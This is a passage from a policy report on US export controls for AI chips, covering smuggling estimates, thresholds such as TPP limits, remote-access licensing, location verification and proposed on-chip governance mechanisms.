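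Better software doesn't remove this disadvantage. If a new method halves the calculations needed to train a model, Tencent needs half as many H20s, but an American competitor also needs half as many H100s. Some methods, such as those that make up for slow connections, help users of weak chips more, but developers everywhere use most of the techniques in the paper.

The argument is much stronger if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability, because the number of H20s needed to reach that level falls as methods improve, and eventually a company can afford them. The 2023 limits could still help keep American developers ahead by making each Chinese model more expensive. The Bureau gave both kinds of reason. It wanted to limit specific military uses, such as guidance for hypersonic missiles, and to stop China from surpassing the military capability of the United States and its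 allies.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Published estimates of smuggling use different methods and differ widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide largely because the estimate depends on reported smuggling and on judgements about how much goes unreported.

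In July 2025, the Financial Times found from sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 requirement. If a server with eight chips cost $500,000, that would be 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, which is 64,000 chips a year at the same rate. The $1 billion is a minimum because it leaves out deals that the reporters did not find, but the annual figure could be too high because sales may have been unusually high that quarter, while the H20 was unavailable.

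Criminal cases provide the firmest evidence of chip smuggling, but they also give the lowest figures for its scale. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the 140,000 estimated to have been smuggled in 2024. Either investigators catch only a small share of smuggling or the estimate is too high, and court records can't show which.

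The difference between the estimates matters for judging the 2023 rule. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in a year, all as fast as an H100, those chips would have the combined calculating speed of about 940,000 H20s, and smuggling would have offset much of what the rule withheld. If they moved 10,000, the equivalent would be about 67,000 H20s, and the rule would have worked fairly well.

All these estimates cover a period when Chinese companies could not lawfully buy an H100 or H200. Licensed H200s should reduce demand for smuggled ones if both governments allow enough licensed sales. Buyers who want Blackwell chips still have no licensed alternative to smuggled ones.

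## Which lessons carry over to AI hardware, and which do not?

The history of furnaces, lathes, motor drives and early computers suggests that regulators writing limits for AI chips should measure the capability that worries them rather than a convenient proxy, expect manufacturers to design products right up to the limit, and distrust performance caps that software can remove. They should also set dates for review and keep a catch-all control. AI chips differ from the earlier equipment in that a handful of firms design the leading ones, buyers can join thousands of them together, and people can use them without owning them or being in the same country.

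### Measuring the capability of concern

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members replaced positioning accuracy with repeatability in their controls on machine tools because measured accuracy depended partly on corrections stored in the controller. The first US chip limits had a similar fault, because Nvidia could get a chip outside them by slowing its connections to other chips without reducing its computing speed.

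The comparison with machine tools weakens over time. A lathe's accuracy will matter for the same reasons in ten years, but how much each property of a chip matters depends on the software developers run on it. Memory bandwidth, for example, became more important when models began generating long chains of reasoning, even though the chips had not changed.

Governments also worry about what an AI model can do, which no measurement of a chip can show. The amount of computation used to train the model is a closer measure of this, and limits can be based on it. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a limit is harder to check than a chip's TPP, because regulators have to rely on the developer's figure, while an independent laboratory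 can test a chip before export.

The lesson therefore carries over as a warning that any measure of a chip will be a proxy, so regulators need several measures and should expect to replace them.

### Expecting products at the limit

Nvidia's H20, 1.3 per cent below a TPP limit, is the chip industry's equivalent of the 599 Hz motor drive. This lesson carries over almost unchanged, and regulators are better placed to act on it for chips. Dozens of companies make motor drives, so officials could not easily have asked each one how it would respond to a 600 Hz limit. For chips, they could ask Nvidia and AMD in two meetings and compare a draft limit with the products both companies plan to release.

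Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, which gives regulators another place to check. Under a US rule from January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer comes from certain countries.

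Consultation has a drawback, because the companies that know most about future chips also have the most to lose from a strict limit. A company that learns the limit early can start designing products to stay within it, as some drive makers did after 2012. Chinese designers such as Huawei have no reason to take part.

### Distrusting limits that software can lift

The nuclear suppliers control software and keys that release a drive's withheld performance, and the 2022 chip rule covered chips that a customer could reprogram to exceed the limit. Both precautions make sense because a software limit can fail even when nobody attacks it. In 2021, Nvidia used software to limit how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

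Unlike makers of most industrial equipment, a chip manufacturer can also permanently disable part of the circuitry. A workshop might give a furnace a new lining and power supply, but hardly any buyer can rework a finished processor. Regulators can therefore trust a reduction in the silicon more than most caps on industrial machines. A software cap deserves as little trust on a chip as on a drive, and safeguards that run in ordinary software, such as location reporting, need protection too.

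### Setting dates for review

The MTOPS limit on computers was often out of date by the time it became law. AI is moving faster. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 16 in two years. Chips improve more slowly. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, they become about 2.6 times as fast in two years. Ansari criticises the EU's training threshold for staying fixed while the field grows. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them.

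Reviews of the computer limit nearly always raised it, because ordinary buyers needed faster machines. For AI chips, it is less clear whether a limit should be raised or lowered. Faster ordinary chips are a reason to raise it, but better training methods let a buyer do more with the same chip, which is a reason to lower it. The first reason matters more to a government that wants to preserve a lead over China, and the second to one that wants to keep China below a fixed level of capability.

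Review dates are therefore even more useful for AI chips than for lasers or lathes. But raising the control threshold automatically each year would settle what the control is meant to achieve without anyone discussing it.

### Adding up a cluster

A limit on each chip ignores how many chips a buyer has. Suppose a company buys 20,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, too low for any paragraph of the US entry. Together they have

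20,000 × 1,500 = 30,000,000 TPP,

which is as much as about 1,900 H100s.

That total is a ceiling. It leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from their own memory or from one another, and the second problem usually grows with the number of chips. Suppose the small chips run at 15 per cent of their maximum speed and the H100s at 40 per cent. The 20,000 chips would then do the work of

(30,000,000 × 0.15) / (15,824 × 0.40) ≈ 710 H100s.

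The sum also omits the electricity, buildings and networking that the larger number of chips needs. TPP uses each chip's highest result across all bit lengths, so it can overstate performance on a task that needs a different bit length.

TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips run. It is a rate, so a buyer who can wait twice as long needs only half as many chips for the same calculation, if the chips work equally well together.

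The Beowulf clusters of the 1990s are therefore a much closer precedent for AI chips than presses or lathes are. The limit on performance density discourages such clusters, but it doesn't cap the number of chips either.

### Renting instead of buying

The case for keeping a catch-all is strong. In April 2025, a US government letter stopped sales of the H20 even though no published limit covered it. But a catch-all for equipment normally applies when someone exports or transfers something, and a company in Shanghai can send its data to a computer in Malaysia and get the results back without any chip crossing a border.

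The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A foreign data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if selling the company those chips required a licence.

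The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this opening. An exporter now needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if the centre's customers have an ultimate parent company in one of these places. Officials consider each application on its merits.

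Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12 million TPP, summed across all the chips such companies can access. Data centres networked to work as a unit count as one. The requirement also applies if a centre starts serving these customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already provided this much computing to them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

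This is a limit on combined computing power, which the chip entry lacked. In H100s, it comes to

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

In the earlier example, about 750 H100s could train a model like Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in 85 days. Running at the same 40 per cent of maximum speed, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold therefore allows the training of a model that was strong in 2024, but makes it impractical to train one with many times as much computation.

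Data-centre operators will probably sign contracts just under 12 million TPP, for the same reason that drive makers chose 599 Hz. The rule also covers only chips on the control list, so it would not apply to the cluster of 20,000 small chips, even though that cluster's TPP is two and a half times the threshold.

The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts on shopping sites and social media, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. Like the nuclear list's exemption for wafer furnaces, this exemption depends on purpose, but a data centre can change what its chips do within hours. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers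 who disguise their work.

Even so, a rented chip can be easier to supervise than one in the buyer's possession. A cloud company already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and it can cut off a customer the same day. Regulators lose that advantage if the company is careless, sympathetic to the customer, or unable to find out who owns the customer. The lesson about catch-all controls carries over, but the control has to cover the supply of computing as well as the export of machines.

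### Limiting total quantities

If the danger lies in large numbers of chips, a government can limit the number. The most ambitious US attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. In most countries other than close allies and arms-embargoed states, a buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. Larger purchases would have counted towards a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, unless the buyer had special approval.

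Some of the largest cloud companies could have obtained such approval, but they would have faced a quota of their own. The regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, bars certain approved operators from placing more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside a listed group of countries.

Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. As a result, nobody knows how well national quotas would have worked. They fit the problem better than a per-chip limit, but officials would have had to count chips across many countries, update the count after resales, and tell friendly governments how much computing their economies could have.

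The January 2026 rule keeps a narrower quantity limit, which caps a manufacturer's shipments of an H200-class chip to China at half of its American shipments. This limit is easier to administer because it uses the manufacturer's own sales records. It protects American customers' share of the supply but sets no fixed ceiling on Chinese computing power, because the amount a manufacturer may apply to send to China rises in proportion to its American shipments of the chip.

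### Licensing by customer

A government can also require a licence because of who the buyer is, wherever the chips will go. The United States has done this since 2023 for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Lowering a chip's TPP doesn't change who the buyer is, but the requirement applies only to chips on the list.

The difficulty is identifying the customer. Quartz (2026), summarising Reuters reporting, describes concern that Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. The opportunity arose after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated that rule and had applied all along.

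The November rule adds a requirement based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they file reports. A customs officer can check a destination much more easily than a chain of ownership, but the rule also requires a licence for sales to honest Brazilian companies.

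### Checking where a chip is

Customer-based licensing would work better if officials could find out whether a chip had stayed with the approved customer. In one method of location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out China, because the nearest Chinese city is more than twice as far away. A reply after 60 milliseconds would reveal little about the chip's location, since a slow network can also delay the reply from a nearby chip.

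The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some way of detecting diversion. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the support to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server company Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

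The Act is now in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, but none of the three is law yet. The Swedish report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) says the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with votes in both chambers to follow.

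The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks inside chips. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although the department could still order surprise visits.

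Reports conflict on whether the tracking technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in, which supports Foster's account. Checking the location of cooperative customers' chips seems feasible now, but Nvidia's reported assurance doesn't establish how well a check would work against a smuggler.

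Chip companies worry most about losing sales, since a foreign buyer may prefer a product that doesn't report to an American company, and Chinese manufacturers would gladly advertise one. Supporters expect verification to help sales. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they argue that reliable checks would let companies sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would go on to China. Both could be right about different customers, since verification would help most where a licence would otherwise be refused and would mainly be a nuisance where buyers can already get chips freely.

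How much privacy a chip's owner loses depends on what the check reports. A message showing only that a chip is within 800 kilometres of Singapore reveals very little. A central register of every chip would show how much computing each bank, laboratory or ministry owns, and an on-site audit would reveal more.

### Building controls into the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms go further than location checks. They are functions in the chip that report its use or restrict what it can do. For example, a chip could count its calculations and stop when it reached its licensed limit. In principle, this would solve the aggregation problem, because regulators could limit total computation instead of estimating it from the speed of each chip.

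Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on AI computing, some of which need no change to the chip. Each rating applies to the most advanced publicly documented version of the mechanism. The table lists five of the monitoring mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Measuring a data centre's power use | Deployable now for rough detection |
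| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now if the data centre cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Needs research and development |

The most useful mechanism for limiting total calculation is thus the least ready. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up at most

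10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of the transistors in an H100. The H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control that an adversary wants to defeat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, that would be between mid-2032 and 2035.

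A mechanism that can restrict a chip also creates a security risk, because whoever controls it might switch off another country's computers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The dispute shows that such a mechanism could reduce sales even if it worked as intended.

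Aarne and Petrie (2025) respond to this objection in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by proposing a separate processor that would oversee the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Governments could review an open design together, or two rival blocs could each supply a processor and require their outputs to match. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could accept this duplication if it raised the overhead from, say, 5 per cent of the chip to 10 per cent.

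They also want inspectors to test finished devices at random. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, and 1,000 in a large production run had been compromised, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Testing one device in a hundred would make detection almost certain, if the test can recognise a compromised device. Industrial export controls rarely involve this much inspection. Such inspection is more practical for AI chips because so few factories make them, but Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated until the development work is finished.

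None of this would add a counter to chips that companies have already bought. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register existing AI chips and watch for stockpiles, which would mean tracking the chips after sale, as with ordinary equipment. Regulators might gradually worry less about the old chips as newer ones outperformed them, but a large stock could remain useful for years, especially for running models.
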